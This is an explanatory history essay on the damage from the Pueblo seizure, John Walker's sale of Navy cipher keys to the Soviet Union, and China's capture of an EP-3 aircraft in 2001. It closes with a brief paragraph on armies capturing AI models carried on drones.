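NSA's final report calls the exposure of American signals intelligence methods "without precedence in U.S. cryptologic history". NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical Support Material and Collection Equipments* (1968), written ten days after the seizure, assumed that North Korea had captured every document and piece of equipment intact. Another early paper, NSA's *Assessment of the Impact upon the Cryptologic Effort*, called the probable loss "very severe" but hard to assess. Interviews with the crew later showed that the assumption of total capture was not far from the truth.

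NSA was much less sure of the consequences than of how much North Korea could have learned. It warned that North Korea and its allies might make changes that would damage American intelligence over the next ten years, but only if someone successfully translated and interpreted the material. It also noted that most countries are always changing their communications, which made it "extremely difficult" to attribute any particular change to Pueblo. For example, a North Korean unit that adopted new call signs in 1969 might have been responding to the captured papers or making a routine change.

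The best evidence about consequences comes from Southeast Asia, where the harm appears to have been small. After almost 14 months, the joint team had found no sign that enemy ground forces had taken countermeasures because of the captured messages, and no measurable effect on American intelligence gathering in the region. Radio traffic from North Vietnam's supply system became a more valuable source during 1968. The team could not tell whether Hanoi never received the messages or received them but found the remedies too expensive.

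North Korea may have reacted more strongly. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, from the American military's media service, reports that intelligence officials noticed changes in North Korean communications security after the capture. Such changes would be expected, since North Korea certainly had the papers about its own networks. By NSA's reasoning, though, the timing alone does not prove that the papers caused the changes.

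The loss could have done the most damage if the papers reached the Soviet Union or China, but the 1969 assessments contain only assumptions about whether they did. NSA had "no firm evidence" that the North Koreans had shared the papers with anyone, but thought it reasonable to assume that they had or would. Its director, General Carter, told a congressional subcommittee the same in March 1969. The joint team expected the Soviet Union to exploit the broadcast messages quickly if it got them, but thought North Korea would probably struggle to get through them all in time.

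The United States could only limit what it would lose in another capture. NSA began reviewing what its ships and aircraft carried. The joint team recommended that ships print only messages addressed to them and destroy unneeded ones soon after they arrived, instead of keeping them for a period such as 30 days. It also suggested paper that dissolved in water or burned easily, much like the German navy's soluble ink. By late 1969 the Navy had stopped using ships of Pueblo's type to gather intelligence.

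Later historians have mostly added detail. Mobley used more than 200 documents that NSA had released since 2010 and found that they did not fundamentally change the story of the seizure. His damage figures come from the 1969 assessments, so they do not independently confirm those assessments. Writing after Edward Snowden's disclosures, National Security Archive (2014) suggested that Pueblo may still be the most significant compromise of NSA's code secrets ever. That is plausible as a judgement about how much the agency exposed in a single incident. Historians did revise their view of the captured cipher machines after 1985, when the United States discovered that John Walker had been selling keys to the Soviet Union.

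North Korea never returned the ship. In July 2013 it put the refurbished vessel on display at a war museum in Pyongyang. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) described her as the only commissioned US Navy ship then in foreign hands.

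## Pueblo's cipher machines and the keys John Walker sold

Along with Pueblo's intelligence files, North Korea captured the machines that enciphered American naval messages. NSA worried much less about the machines than about the files. It had designed the machines on Kerckhoffs's principle, to stay secure in enemy hands as long as the keys were secret, and the Navy quickly replaced the keys. In its final report, NSA rated the threat to American communications from the machines' loss "zero to minimal". It didn't know that John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had been selling keys to the Soviet Union since before the ship sailed.

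### The four cipher systems

| Machine | Number aboard | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL-47 | 1 | Enciphered a message with rotors before an operator transmitted it |
| KW-7 | 2 | Enciphered and deciphered teleprinter traffic as it passed over a radio link |
| KWR-37 | 3 | Received the Navy's intelligence broadcast, which the crew kept on paper rolls |
| KG-14 | 4 | Worked with the KWR-37 to receive other fleet broadcasts |

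Pueblo had no use for its KG-14s. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the naval command in Japan told the crew to keep the machines, but they had handed in the current keys and operating instructions before sailing and could not have received a KG-14 broadcast. The KG-14 was also fairly new, and NSA knew of no earlier case of an enemy obtaining one.

The KL-47 was an old machine related to Enigma. The other three machines were electronic. Each used its key to generate a long, random-looking stream of signals. The sender combined this stream with the text, and a receiver with the same key removed it. The KW-7's operator set the key by wiring a plug from a printed list. According to *Radioman 3 & 2* (1978), a Navy training manual, the KWR-37's operator loaded a new key card every day, about 45 minutes before a fixed restart time.

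Pueblo's crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. They knocked components off circuit boards and left most of the pieces on the deck. They didn't reach the second KW-7 until the North Koreans had boarded. By then they could not find a sledgehammer or fire axe, so they threw its boards against a wall. NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could assemble at least one working KW-7, KWR-37 and KG-14 from the surviving boards and spare parts. The KL-47 would have been harder to restore because the men had broken its rotors.

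One technician gave his interrogators simplified diagrams of the KW-7 with errors in them. The interrogators missed the errors at first, but an electronics expert later pointed them out. When the technician pleaded a poor memory, the expert produced the diagrams from the captured manual and told him to explain them. North Korea publicised the intelligence files but not the cipher material. NSA concluded that the North Koreans understood the need to hide how much they had learned from it.

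### NSA's argument, step by step

NSA's case that the loss was tolerable ran roughly as follows:

1. The enemy has the machines and understands them.
2. Without the key, a machine cannot read a message.
3. The United States has replaced the captured keys.
4. The captured machines therefore pose little or no threat to American communications.

The first premise was close to the truth, and there was good evidence for the second. NSA had designed the KW-7 for front-line units, which were bound to lose some. American forces had already lost eight in Southeast Asia, and NSA presumed that the enemy had obtained four of them. Rijmenants writes in *History TSEC KL 7* (2025) that the designers of the KL-7, which was compatible with the KL-47, meant it to resist codebreakers who knew its technical details. In NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), the agency's deputy director,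 Louis Tordella, made the same claim for all American machines and put the threat to future messages at zero. NSA was slightly more cautious in its final report, where it allowed that knowing the design might help codebreakers if computers ever became powerful enough.

But having the machine did save an enemy work. A codebreaker who has never seen a cipher machine must first work out what it does, and NSA estimated that this would have taken the Soviet Union years for the KG-14. Someone who already had the machine could use any key as soon as he got it.

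That made the third premise very important. The Navy withdrew the January keys for the main systems within a day and replaced the February and March keys that Pueblo had carried in reserve. By 1 March it had also replaced the minor tactical codes. These changes protected future messages from the captured keys, but they did not protect messages already sent, and they gave no protection if the enemy had another source of keys.

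NSA considered another source unlikely but possible. Pueblo's general manuals described how the Navy distributed its keys, including when each key took effect, where the Navy stored reserve copies and how often it took inventory. The agency expected Communist intelligence services to use this information to steal keys more systematically.

### Old keys and recorded messages

Changing the keys does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. Hut 8 used expired keys captured from the Krebs to read messages from February 1941.

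A Navy directive required ships to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. Pueblo should have destroyed her November 1967 keys by 15 December and her December keys by 15 January, eight days before her capture. The Navy had posted her a list authorising the destruction, but the Post Office returned it undelivered. The directive required custodians to destroy keys even without the list. Pueblo's old keys were still aboard when the North Koreans took her.

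The table counts the separate networks and broadcasts whose keys NSA presumed lost. It leaves out minor codes that protected messages only briefly, and a one-time pad whose used pages the crew had already destroyed. The KWR-37 was the receiver in the KW-37 system.

| Keys for | KL-47 | KW-7 | KW-37 | KG-14 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1967 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 34 |
| December 1967 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
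| January 1968 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If the custodian had destroyed the November keys on time, the total would have fallen by almost three quarters. Each key also exposed the messages of everyone who had used it, not just Pueblo's.

The January key hardly mattered for the intelligence broadcast, because the North Koreans could read most of that month's messages on the paper rolls. The November and December keys mattered more. If the broadcast ran at the same rate during those 61 days as on the 19 days the rolls cover, the keys would have made another 22,000 to 26,000 messages readable.

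Reading the broadcasts still required recordings of them. NSA thought that North Korea could not intercept and store American traffic on that scale, but that the Soviet Union could and was already collecting a massive amount. An intelligence service has good reason to keep messages it can't read, since it may get the key later. Tordella's report also said the recordings had to be accurately timed, presumably because the codebreaker had to line up each one with the right point in the machine's stream of signals.

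NSA never established how much the old keys had exposed. In January 1968 officials assumed that the ship had followed the directive, so nobody reviewed the November and December traffic. They learned that it had not when the crew came home eleven months later. By then much of the American record of the broadcasts no longer existed.

### What Walker sold

Walker joined the Navy in 1955 and rose to run the radio room of a nuclear missile submarine. By 1967 he was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money because his bar was struggling. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that in October he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a list of the following month's KL-47 keys. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief there, had the list compared with NSA papers from another spy and decided it was genuine.

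In early January 1968, shortly before North Korea seized Pueblo, Walker supplied a KW-7 key list. According to Station HYPO, he delivered it at a dead drop, a hiding place for exchanging packages, in the Virginia countryside. Some accounts say he began spying in December 1967 or in 1968, but October 1967 seems the best date because Walker, Solomatin and another KGB officer, Oleg Kalugin, all later gave it.

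Most of what Walker sold was probably out of date, although people often describe him as having sold current keys for more than 17 years. The KL-47 list he took to the embassy was for a future month, but Johnson (1999) writes in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an official NSA history, that the operation was "built around supplying used KW-7 key". The person responsible for a key had 72 hours to destroy it after it expired, and Walker copied keys before they were destroyed.

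Walker also said that he had supplied mostly old keys, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that the KGB had advised him to avoid future ones. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him, but the KGB planned only two drops a year, which supports his account. In January 1968 Pueblo held no keys for dates after March. If other commands received their keys about as far ahead, most of those in a half-yearly package would have expired by the time Moscow got them. The Soviet Union could still have used them, like Pueblo's November keys, to read messages it had recorded.

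The Navy knew at once that it had lost Pueblo, but when Walker photographed a key, the original stayed in the safe and nothing appeared to be missing. In a thesis whose abstract appears in Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, Major Laura Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys and concluded that the Navy's auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". Without a known loss, the Navy had no reason to replace the copied keys early or to worry about messages already sent.

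Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, who was supplying material by the summer of 1975. Walker retired from the Navy the next year and passed on what Whitworth gave him. He later brought in his brother Arthur and his son Michael. His former wife, Barbara, told the FBI about him in November 1984, and agents arrested him on 20 May 1985. Johnson reports that the Soviet Union had paid him more than a million dollars.

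### How the keys and the machines fitted together

A KW-7 key list showed an operator how to wire a plug. Someone who had never seen the machine would have only a page of settings for an unknown device. Pueblo could supply two machines, their manuals and technicians who could explain them. With the right key, a KW-7 from one network could read messages from another, so a machine captured in the Pacific could be used with keys from the Atlantic headquarters where Walker worked.

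The Soviets gained least from Pueblo's KL-47. NSA thought Moscow almost certainly knew the machine already, since NATO countries held about 10,000 KL-7s that worked the same way. The KGB also gave Walker a device for reading the rotor wiring. The capture was potentially more useful for the KW-37, which needed a printed wiring plate as well as a key card. The Navy issued the plate only to American users. Pueblo's crew broke theirs but left the pieces behind, and NSA thought someone could reconstruct the wiring. A stolen key card would then have been enough to read KW-37 traffic for as long as the Navy kept the same wiring in use.

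All this depends on whether the captured material reached the Soviet Union, which NSA could only assume in 1969. According to the historian Mitchell Lerner, cited by USNI News, North Korea flew almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow within two days of the seizure. The KGB then sent experts to Wonsan, and American intelligence detected a very long fax to Moscow that may have contained the manuals. Streifer (2018) states that Soviet experts took the cipher machines, but gives no source. He also quotes testimony from April 1968 that a satellite had found the ship "in North Korea about 19 miles south of Vladivostok". The border is about 80 miles from Vladivostok, so both details cannot be correct. Moscow probably got the manuals, and perhaps a machine, but the evidence is circumstantial.

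In Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, Solomatin said it was "of no importance" whether North Korea had handed over a working KW-7, because Walker and Whitworth had supplied technical drawings. He is a weak witness on this, since he said a different part of the KGB handled ciphers, and his source for the drawings was a book by his interviewer, Pete Earley. Walker said the KGB had told him to avoid maintenance manuals, which would make sense if it already had those from Pueblo. If Solomatin was right, the ship's main contribution was to let Soviet codebreakers start using Walker's keys sooner.

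The United States could tolerate the loss of a KW-7 while its keys stayed secret, and a stolen key list was less dangerous while the enemy did not understand the machine. Together, the two losses could be serious. NSA assessed the loss of Pueblo by itself because it did not know about Walker. Tordella saw the danger in principle, and warned on 28 July 1969 that what North Korea had learned would "greatly facilitate exploitation of key acquired from clandestine procurement". Walker had been selling keys for 21 months by then.

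How many messages the Soviet Union read is much less certain. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer, claimed that thousands of people had worked on Walker's material and decrypted more than a million messages. Crypto Museum repeats the figure as fact, but Johnson writes that nobody has confirmed it and suggests that Soviet bureaucracy may have wasted much of the material. The figure is at least plausible, because a million messages over 17 and a half years is about 157 a day, less than half of what Pueblo's machines printed from a single broadcast.

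### Did Moscow prompt the seizure?

Kalugin, who managed Walker's case at first, later suggested that the Soviet Union was behind the capture of Pueblo because it wanted the equipment described in Walker's documents. Christensen's *Review of Act of War* recounts that an American television documentary reached the same conclusion in March 1999, astonishing the ship's crew. In 1968, the director of the CIA and the Secretary of Defense had believed that Moscow at least knew of the seizure in advance.

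Soviet records suggest otherwise. Radchenko, in *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo*, found that the seizure surprised Soviet leaders and made them fear that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, would drag them into a war with the United States. On 31 January Kim asked for a promise of military help if the Americans attacked. According to Wilson Center's *We will fight them to the last man*, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev refused to commit himself. In April Brezhnev (1968), in *Excerpt from Leonid Brezhnev's Speech at the April (1968) CC CPSU Plenum*, spoke to his party's Central Committee of "certain peculiarities of the policy of the Korean friends". Wilson Center's *The Pueblo Hostage Crisis* reports that even in December, when the Americans were about to sign the apology, North Korea informed the Soviet ambassador instead of asking his permission.

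The best evidence for Kalugin's story is that Walker delivered his first KW-7 keys only a few weeks before the seizure. Radchenko worked in the archives of the foreign ministry and the party, which might not record a secret request from the KGB. But the KGB would have taken an enormous risk by arranging an attack on an American ship without telling the leadership. It also had less dangerous ways to look for a KW-7, since the Americans had already lost many in Southeast Asia.

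### Did Walker's keys betray operations in Vietnam?

In the early 1970s Walker served in the war zone aboard the supply ship Niagara Falls, where he had access to the Navy's keys for the region. Kalugin maintained that North Vietnam benefited from Walker's spying. According to USNI News, others have claimed that Moscow gave Hanoi information that helped it anticipate B-52 strikes and naval air operations. Solomatin, who helped decide what the KGB shared with Soviet allies, denied this, saying the KGB passed on little, and only in general terms, to avoid exposing Walker.

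Solomatin had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, but his account makes sense. The Allies had protected their reading of Enigma for the same reason. Moscow also needed a current key to warn Hanoi of a particular raid from an intercepted message, and it received most of Walker's keys too late for that. It could still have learned from old messages how the Americans planned their raids and told Hanoi what to look for. Two former KGB officers give conflicting accounts of whether it did.

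## What China gained from the EP-3 at Hainan in 2001

An American EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. In a Top Secret damage assessment that July, investigators from the U.S. Navy and NSA concluded that China had gained little that could help it read American messages, but that it could learn a good deal about how the United States intercepted and analysed other countries' signals. The investigators drew on two rounds of interviews with the 24 crew members, tests of the crew's methods for destroying classified material, and an examination of the aircraft after China returned it.

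In 2003 journalists saw a censored Navy report which, according to Burns, found it "highly probable" that China had obtained classified material the crew had not destroyed. The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017) made the full assessment public, reproducing a copy that Edward Snowden obtained in 2013.

### The collision and the landing

The aircraft had left Okinawa to monitor the communications, radars and weapons systems of China's South Sea Fleet. Two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted it in international airspace, about 70 nautical miles off Hainan. The times below are in GMT, eight hours behind local time.

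| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0043 | Linguists aboard hear fighters preparing to take off from Lingshui, on Hainan |
| 0055 | The crew sees two fighters |
| 0102 to 0104 | One fighter approaches three times, coming within ten feet and then within five |
| 0105 | The fighter hits the EP-3's left outboard propeller |
| 0113 | The EP-3 sends a distress call by secure satellite radio |
| 0134 | The EP-3 lands at Lingshui |
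| About 0200 | The mission commander orders the crew off the aircraft |

The collision broke the fighter in two and killed its pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 lost its nose cone, rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before its pilot and mission commander, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained full control.

The crew had 29 minutes between the collision and the landing. *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (Kan, Best and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Congress, records the times China announced, which give 26 minutes. The Intercept's *Burn After Reading* gives about 40 minutes, which matches neither figure. The crew then spent about 26 more minutes on the ground with soldiers outside.

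Some critics thought Osborn should have ditched the aircraft at sea to protect its secrets. He told The Intercept that this would have killed everyone, because he had no flaps to slow the aircraft and it was 30,000 pounds too heavy for a normal landing. The investigators praised him for saving the crew, but found that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft before landing.

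### Why so much stayed aboard

That finding may seem harsh on people who had just expected to die, but the crew showed that throwing things out was practical. The senior evaluator, who ran intelligence collection on the aircraft, opened a hatch over the wing and threw material out while three others held on to him. He got rid of most of the keys, some magnetic tapes and two laptops, but not the two most sensitive computers.

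The main reason was that the communications specialists thought the aircraft was going to sink. Osborn first told the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare to ditch in the sea and begin emergency destruction. He then decided to land and told the senior evaluator face to face, but nobody told the officer in charge of communications intelligence. Wind noise and tight helmets made the loudspeakers almost useless. Many of the crew learned they were landing only when they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

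The officer expected to ditch, so decided to keep the communications material aboard. The specialists packed papers into leather satchels and put them in a cabinet, and one of the two sensitive computers went into the galley. This would have been correct over water more than 6,000 feet deep, where the squadron's emergency plan required classified material to go down with the aircraft.

Only one of the 24 crew members had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. Another 15 had received some instruction, and eight had received none. The squadron trained in the United States and the communications specialists in Japan, so the members of a full crew often met for the first time on their first mission together. The emergency checklists were aboard, but nobody used them.

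The crew also lacked proper tools. The fire axe was a blunt hatchet about 16 inches long. Someone hammered with the metal box that held the keys until it sprang open and scattered its contents. As on Pueblo, the crew mostly attacked the screens and control panels they could reach, while the sturdier processors behind them survived.

After landing, the crew tore up loose papers and spread the pieces around the cabin. The officer in charge of communications intelligence did not tell Osborn that all the communications material was still there, and Osborn did not order a search. He left the aircraft believing that only scraps and broken equipment remained.

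The investigators called poor training the primary cause of the loss and criticised the commands responsible for that training as well as the crew. But better training would only have improved how the crew handled a chaotic half-hour, whereas the security of the aircraft's cipher equipment did not depend on the crew doing everything right.

### Cipher equipment designed for loss

NSA had designed the EP-3's cipher equipment, like Pueblo's, on the assumption that an enemy would eventually get it. The equipment's security therefore depended on the key, which users normally changed every day.

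The crew threw out an estimated 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks. They also wiped the keys from the 16 cipher machines that stayed aboard. Wiping overwrites the memory several times, and the investigators considered it completely effective. Within 15 hours of the landing, NSA had made sure that all but one of the keys at risk were out of use and replaced.

Replacing the keys probably did more good than throwing them out of the aircraft. The plane was carrying nearly a month of keys and codebook pages that had not yet come into force, far more than the mission needed. Even if the crew had left all of these behind, replacing them would have made them useless.

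New keys could not protect messages that China had already recorded. The crew tore 16 keys and codebooks by hand, mostly for 31 March and 1 April, and left them behind. American experts tore key tape the same way and were able to reassemble it, and some of the crew's torn pieces were missing when the aircraft came home. With a reassembled key and a captured machine, China could have read any messages it had recorded from those two days on the same networks.

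NSA had never established how much Pueblo's old keys exposed. After the EP-3 incident, it asked the people who controlled each Pacific network what they had sent. The two days at issue fell on a weekend, so there was little traffic, and most of what China could have read was low-level tactical reporting that soon went out of date.

The cipher machines left aboard were of limited value to China because other countries had already obtained every type, and parts of one had appeared on internet auction sites. Unlike Pueblo, the EP-3 carried no maintenance manuals for them. The investigators thought China could gain most by studying how the Americans generated random keys and designed their machines to fail safely. If China copied these methods, NSA would find Chinese ciphers harder to break, so the captured equipment threatened American codebreaking more than the security of American messages.

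### The GPS key

The one key that NSA could not replace within 15 hours was for GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Military users relied on the key to check that GPS data was genuine, so China might have used a captured copy to mislead them with false signals. About 250,000 users shared the key, some of them in foreign forces, and nobody had ever replaced it worldwide.

U.S. Space Command, which controlled the key, completed the change by 12 April, 11 days after the landing. It noticed no problems with GPS in the meantime. The change might have taken even longer if Space Command had not learned from recent experience in Europe to give users the next edition of the key in advance.

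The delay of 11 days, nearly 18 times as long as 15 hours, came from the number of people who needed the new key, not from the strength of the cipher. Because a quarter of a million users shared one key, a strip of paper left on a single aircraft could create work for all of them.

The crew could easily have avoided this exposure by loading the keys into an electronic device and leaving the paper in Okinawa. They would then have had no paper keys to tear up. The squadron owned such devices, which store many keys and which an operator can wipe quickly, but it had not put one on the aircraft.

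### Interception tools that relied on destruction

NSA had made no similar plans for losing its interception tools. Its rule was to protect them at all times and destroy them if an enemy was about to take them. This made more sense when the secrets were on paper and in special hardware than when most of them were in software, because a captor can copy software in full from one surviving drive.

The EP-3's built-in equipment was mostly old or commercially available, and Osborn told The Intercept that the aircraft was two weeks away from an upgrade. Chinese engineers examined the equipment closely anyway. The investigators removed more than 500 pieces from the returned aircraft and found one item that someone had put back upside down, as well as circuit boards with tampering visible only under a microscope.

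The important material was on portable computers the crew had carried aboard. According to *The equipment aboard an EP-3E electronic surveillance plane* (2017), the communications-interception equipment was generally unclassified except for two of these computers.

One of the computers on the plane was a rugged model that processed the data passing between radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and their control centres. Someone who can read these signals sees much of what the other side's radar operators see, almost at once. The computer could process 40 such signals from around the world and held detailed notes on 29 of them.

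China was known to use only two of the 40. It could therefore learn less from the computer about how exposed its own signals were than about how to intercept other countries' signals. China could also warn those countries, and the investigators worried that states such as Russia, Iran or Vietnam might then move their signals to cables or to radio methods that are harder to intercept, which would hurt American forces far from China.

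The other computer was a laptop with NSA software for collecting and analysing many kinds of signals. It held the finished programs and their source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. It also held help files, tutorials, a manual on how American analysts classify signals, and sample signals, some of them real intercepts.

China could have used the tools with only the finished programs, but the source code and tutorials could also allow it to change and extend them. The crew did not need the source code or tutorials for the flight, but NSA had distributed its software with everything included. The source code also contained the names of people who worked in intelligence.

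The tutorials on the laptop mattered more because China learned so little from the crew. It held them for 11 days, but the investigators concluded that nobody had revealed anything about codes or interception. They wrote that the Chinese questioners accepted even unbelievable answers and did not press for more. Osborn, however, told The Intercept that the Chinese had threatened to imprison the crew indefinitely unless he let them question the specialists. By either account, China got far less from the crew than North Korea had got from the Pueblo's.

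The version of the software aboard dated from 1999, and the investigators were confident that it would not help China break American ciphers or find flaws in its own.

China also kept a tape of 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications, some enciphered and some not. The tape was locked in its recorder because the crew had cut the power while trying to destroy equipment. Jason Healey, a former Air Force signals intelligence officer, told The Intercept that a tape with both enciphered and plain versions could hint at how the Americans decrypted messages. That would be true if the plain parts were decrypted copies of the enciphered ones. But the investigators described the plain parts as speech that identified the people talking, which sounds more like sailors speaking without encryption, in which case the tape revealed much less than Healey feared.

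### Why investigators think China copied the drives

Both sensitive computers came back with the aircraft. The laptop and the other computer's hard drive looked undamaged from the outside, but the disks inside both drives had shattered.

The investigators first had to rule out that the crew had damaged the drives. Someone had thrown the rugged computer to the floor because its drive was locked in place. Testers at the Aberdeen Test Center planned to throw an identical computer down from about five feet, once and then four times in a row, with a fresh drive for each round. The drives survived the tests undamaged. The investigators concluded that Chinese experts had copied the original drives and then destroyed them. Two special circuit boards were also missing from the computer.

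China probably copied the drives before destroying them, although this cannot be proved from the shattered disks. An accident is unlikely to have broken drives in two separate computers while leaving so little damage on the outside. China also had little reason to destroy secrets it had not yet read, and breaking the drives hid which files its experts had opened. The investigators reached the same conclusion about a third computer, a laptop used for radar intelligence, whose drive they found elsewhere in the aircraft. They thought the drive had probably survived the crew's attack with the axe, and that China had then copied and destroyed it.

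The tests also raise doubts about the crew's memories. The test plan for the sensitive laptop called for a person weighing 180 to 200 pounds to stamp on an identical model until it broke into pieces. This suggests that at least one crew member remembered doing something similar. Yet the real laptop came back unmarked, and the investigators concluded that it had gone into the galley undamaged. The crew had gone on leave after short first interviews, and their accounts were less accurate when they were interviewed again more than 30 days later.

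If China had kept the two computers, the investigators might have believed that the crew had destroyed one of them. They acknowledged that their findings could easily have been worse without the returned equipment. Pueblo's equipment did not come back, so NSA could not make this check, and its estimates of what the ship's crew destroyed are less reliable than those for the EP-3.

### Could a better design have protected the computers?

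Physical destruction was a poor way to protect the data on a hard drive. None of the tests on the three types of computer did enough damage for the investigators to rule out data recovery. Air Force special operations crews planned to destroy their hard drives with an axe or a 9mm pistol.

Overwriting the data would have taken too long. The Air Force's RC-135, a larger surveillance aircraft, had a command that overwrote all its disks, but it took about three hours. The EP-3's crew left the aircraft 55 minutes after the collision. Even an overwrite that met the Air Force's goal of less than 30 minutes would have taken almost the whole flight to Hainan.

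The investigators considered encryption more promising. If a computer encrypts everything on its drive, the crew need only erase a short key to make all the files unreadable. NSA already used this idea for cipher machines, and encrypting drives would extend it to interception tools. Anyone who found a computer running with a user logged in could still read its files, so the crew would have to shut it down or erase the key, but that is much easier than smashing a drive in a damaged aircraft.

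The investigators also recommended carrying less material. The source code, old reports and notes on distant countries would have been safe whatever the crew did if they had been left behind. The instructions for the mission itself, many of which were on paper, would have been harder to leave behind.

### What the tasking documents gave away

Some of the most damaging documents were guides to what the crew should look for. One was a manual for collecting radar signals, stored on a disk at an operator's position. Like Pueblo's intelligence requirements, it exposed specific gaps in American knowledge because it listed what collectors still needed to find.

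Some of the gaps concerned suspected wartime reserve modes, which are radar settings that a military avoids using in peacetime so that nobody can study them. A Chinese officer who found one of his radars in the manual could make sure nobody used the hidden mode near American aircraft, or transmit a misleading signal that matched what the Americans expected to find.

Another captured document listed the operating characteristics of most known radars, as the United States understood them at the Secret level. Chinese officers could read the two documents together to see what the Americans knew and the limits of that knowledge.

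The investigators thought the most sensitive communications documents were paper instructions for intercepting Chinese military data links and microwave signals. The instructions listed frequencies, data rates and dish sizes, which showed how closely the Americans had studied these systems. Some also referred to an advanced Chinese communications system still under development. China could infer that the United States had a way of learning about its systems before they entered service, and could tighten security at the institutes that designed them.

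Other papers revealed how the Americans gathered intelligence. Training notes described the organisation, tests and communications of China's programme for launching ballistic missiles from submarines. China probably assumed that the United States had this information, but probably did not realise that it could come from intercepted signals. The documents also showed that the Americans could locate Chinese submarines by their transmissions and tell one vessel from another. From this, China's navy could work out which signals to change.

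Kan and colleagues reported in 2001 that observers expected China to benefit mainly by learning which targets the United States was monitoring and how successfully. The later list of captured documents supports that view.

Documents and software on the aircraft also identified several dozen people at NSA and at a naval intelligence station in Japan. Travel orders and other papers gave home addresses and social security numbers. NSA could replace a cryptographic key in hours, but it could only warn these people, some of whom might lose future postings or have to avoid certain travel.

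### What the ratings mean

The U.S. Navy and NSA investigators rated damage by how hard it would be to recover:

- Low: little or no damage, from which the United States could recover with normal effort.
- Medium: significant damage, from which it could recover with concerted effort.
- High: grave damage, from which it could not recover.

| Area | Rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cipher machines and keys | Low | The machines were useless without keys, and NSA replaced the keys quickly |
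| All signals intelligence against China | Low | The aircraft carried nothing about satellites or clandestine collection |
| Tactical signals intelligence against China | Medium | The computers and documents showed how aircraft and other mobile units worked |

The ratings do not measure how much China learned. Even if China had read every file on the sensitive laptop, the damage could be rated medium if NSA could find other ways to get the same information.

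The investigators assumed that China exploited everything it captured and used the knowledge to its best advantage, but even these worst-case ratings are not an upper limit. The crew had left only an incomplete inventory in Okinawa, and the investigators did not know about some of the classified material until the aircraft came back. They also warned that the damage could increase if China shared what it had learned, and named eight countries to watch, including Russia, North Korea and Pakistan.

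Some of the material may not have been new to China. Russia had already obtained many of the NSA directives on the aircraft, though there was no direct evidence that it had passed them on. The investigators also wrote that the capture of Pueblo had given China insight into American interception, but they gave no evidence for this. In 1969 NSA could only assume that China might see the papers from Pueblo.

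By July 2001 NSA had not detected any change in Chinese or other communications as a result of the landing. This is weak evidence that the damage was small, because if China had decided in April to change its military call signs and frequencies nationwide, it might barely have started by July. The last such change, in the early 1980s, took two years. NSA needed several months to recover from it, and in 2001 still had not completely worked out the call-sign system. It expected that recovering from another change could take from several months to a few years.

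The investigators thought a nationwide change unlikely because widespread encryption would be expensive and cumbersome. China was already modernising its communications, and they expected the captured material to speed up existing plans at most. As with Pueblo, that would make any effect hard to prove.

### Hersh's report of graver damage

In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that the United States had not understood the extent of the loss until late 2008. According to The Intercept's summary, Hersh reported that shortly after Barack Obama's election the NSA picked up a large volume of American communications that China had intercepted, including details of planned naval movements. American officials reportedly believed that China was boasting of its ability to decipher American signals and wanted the NSA to find the messages.

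If China learned to read American messages from the EP-3, the low rating for cipher damage was badly wrong. But The Intercept points out that Hersh did not explain why anyone connected the intercepts with the aircraft. Without that explanation, his report is evidence that China was reading some American messages in 2008, but not that it learned how from the EP-3.

China could not have used the captured keys to decipher messages from 2008, because they had gone out of use more than seven years before. It would have needed newer keys or a flaw in the cipher machines. Its engineers might have found a flaw by studying the machines from the EP-3. But others had already obtained machines of every type left aboard, and the investigators had strong evidence that China was trying hard to get them. So even if China did find a flaw in one of those types, it could have found it in a machine from another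 source.

A more plausible explanation would be a spy who sold keys, as John Walker did, because China could then have used those keys with the captured machines. China might also have found the naval plans on a hacked computer or in unencrypted messages. Hersh's account, as The Intercept describes it, does not rule out any of these possibilities.

The supposed boast is also odd. By advertising its success, China would have risked the kind of cipher change that the British avoided by hiding the capture of U-110. A government might do this to intimidate a new president, but it would be giving up a very valuable source.

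Later evidence does little to settle the matter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's undated official history, *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*, states that China gathered a large amount of material from the aircraft. That agrees with the 2001 assessment and does not suggest that China could read American messages. Healey and the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson told The Intercept in 2017 that the moderate ratings did not surprise them, but they were commenting on a document from 2001. Richelson added that nobody can judge the real effect of a loss so soon after it happens. The NSA declined to comment.

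The Intercept published the assessment under the title "10th Anniversary Edition", which suggests that someone reissued it around 2011, after the discovery that Hersh described and after his article appeared. The text still had its original ratings. This is only weak evidence against Hersh's account, because officials could have reissued an old document for training and kept any worse findings in a more secret file.

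On this evidence, the low rating for cipher damage is more credible than Hersh's account. The medium rating for tactical signals intelligence is harder to judge, because nobody has published a study of whether China changed its signals after July 2001.

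## What a captured copy of an AI model holds

Armies now risk losing AI models the way the US Navy lost the software on the EP-3's portable computers. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that carry a trained model on a small computer, and some of them reach the ground intact. A captured language model would hold far more information than a drone's model, but much of it would be harder to extract.

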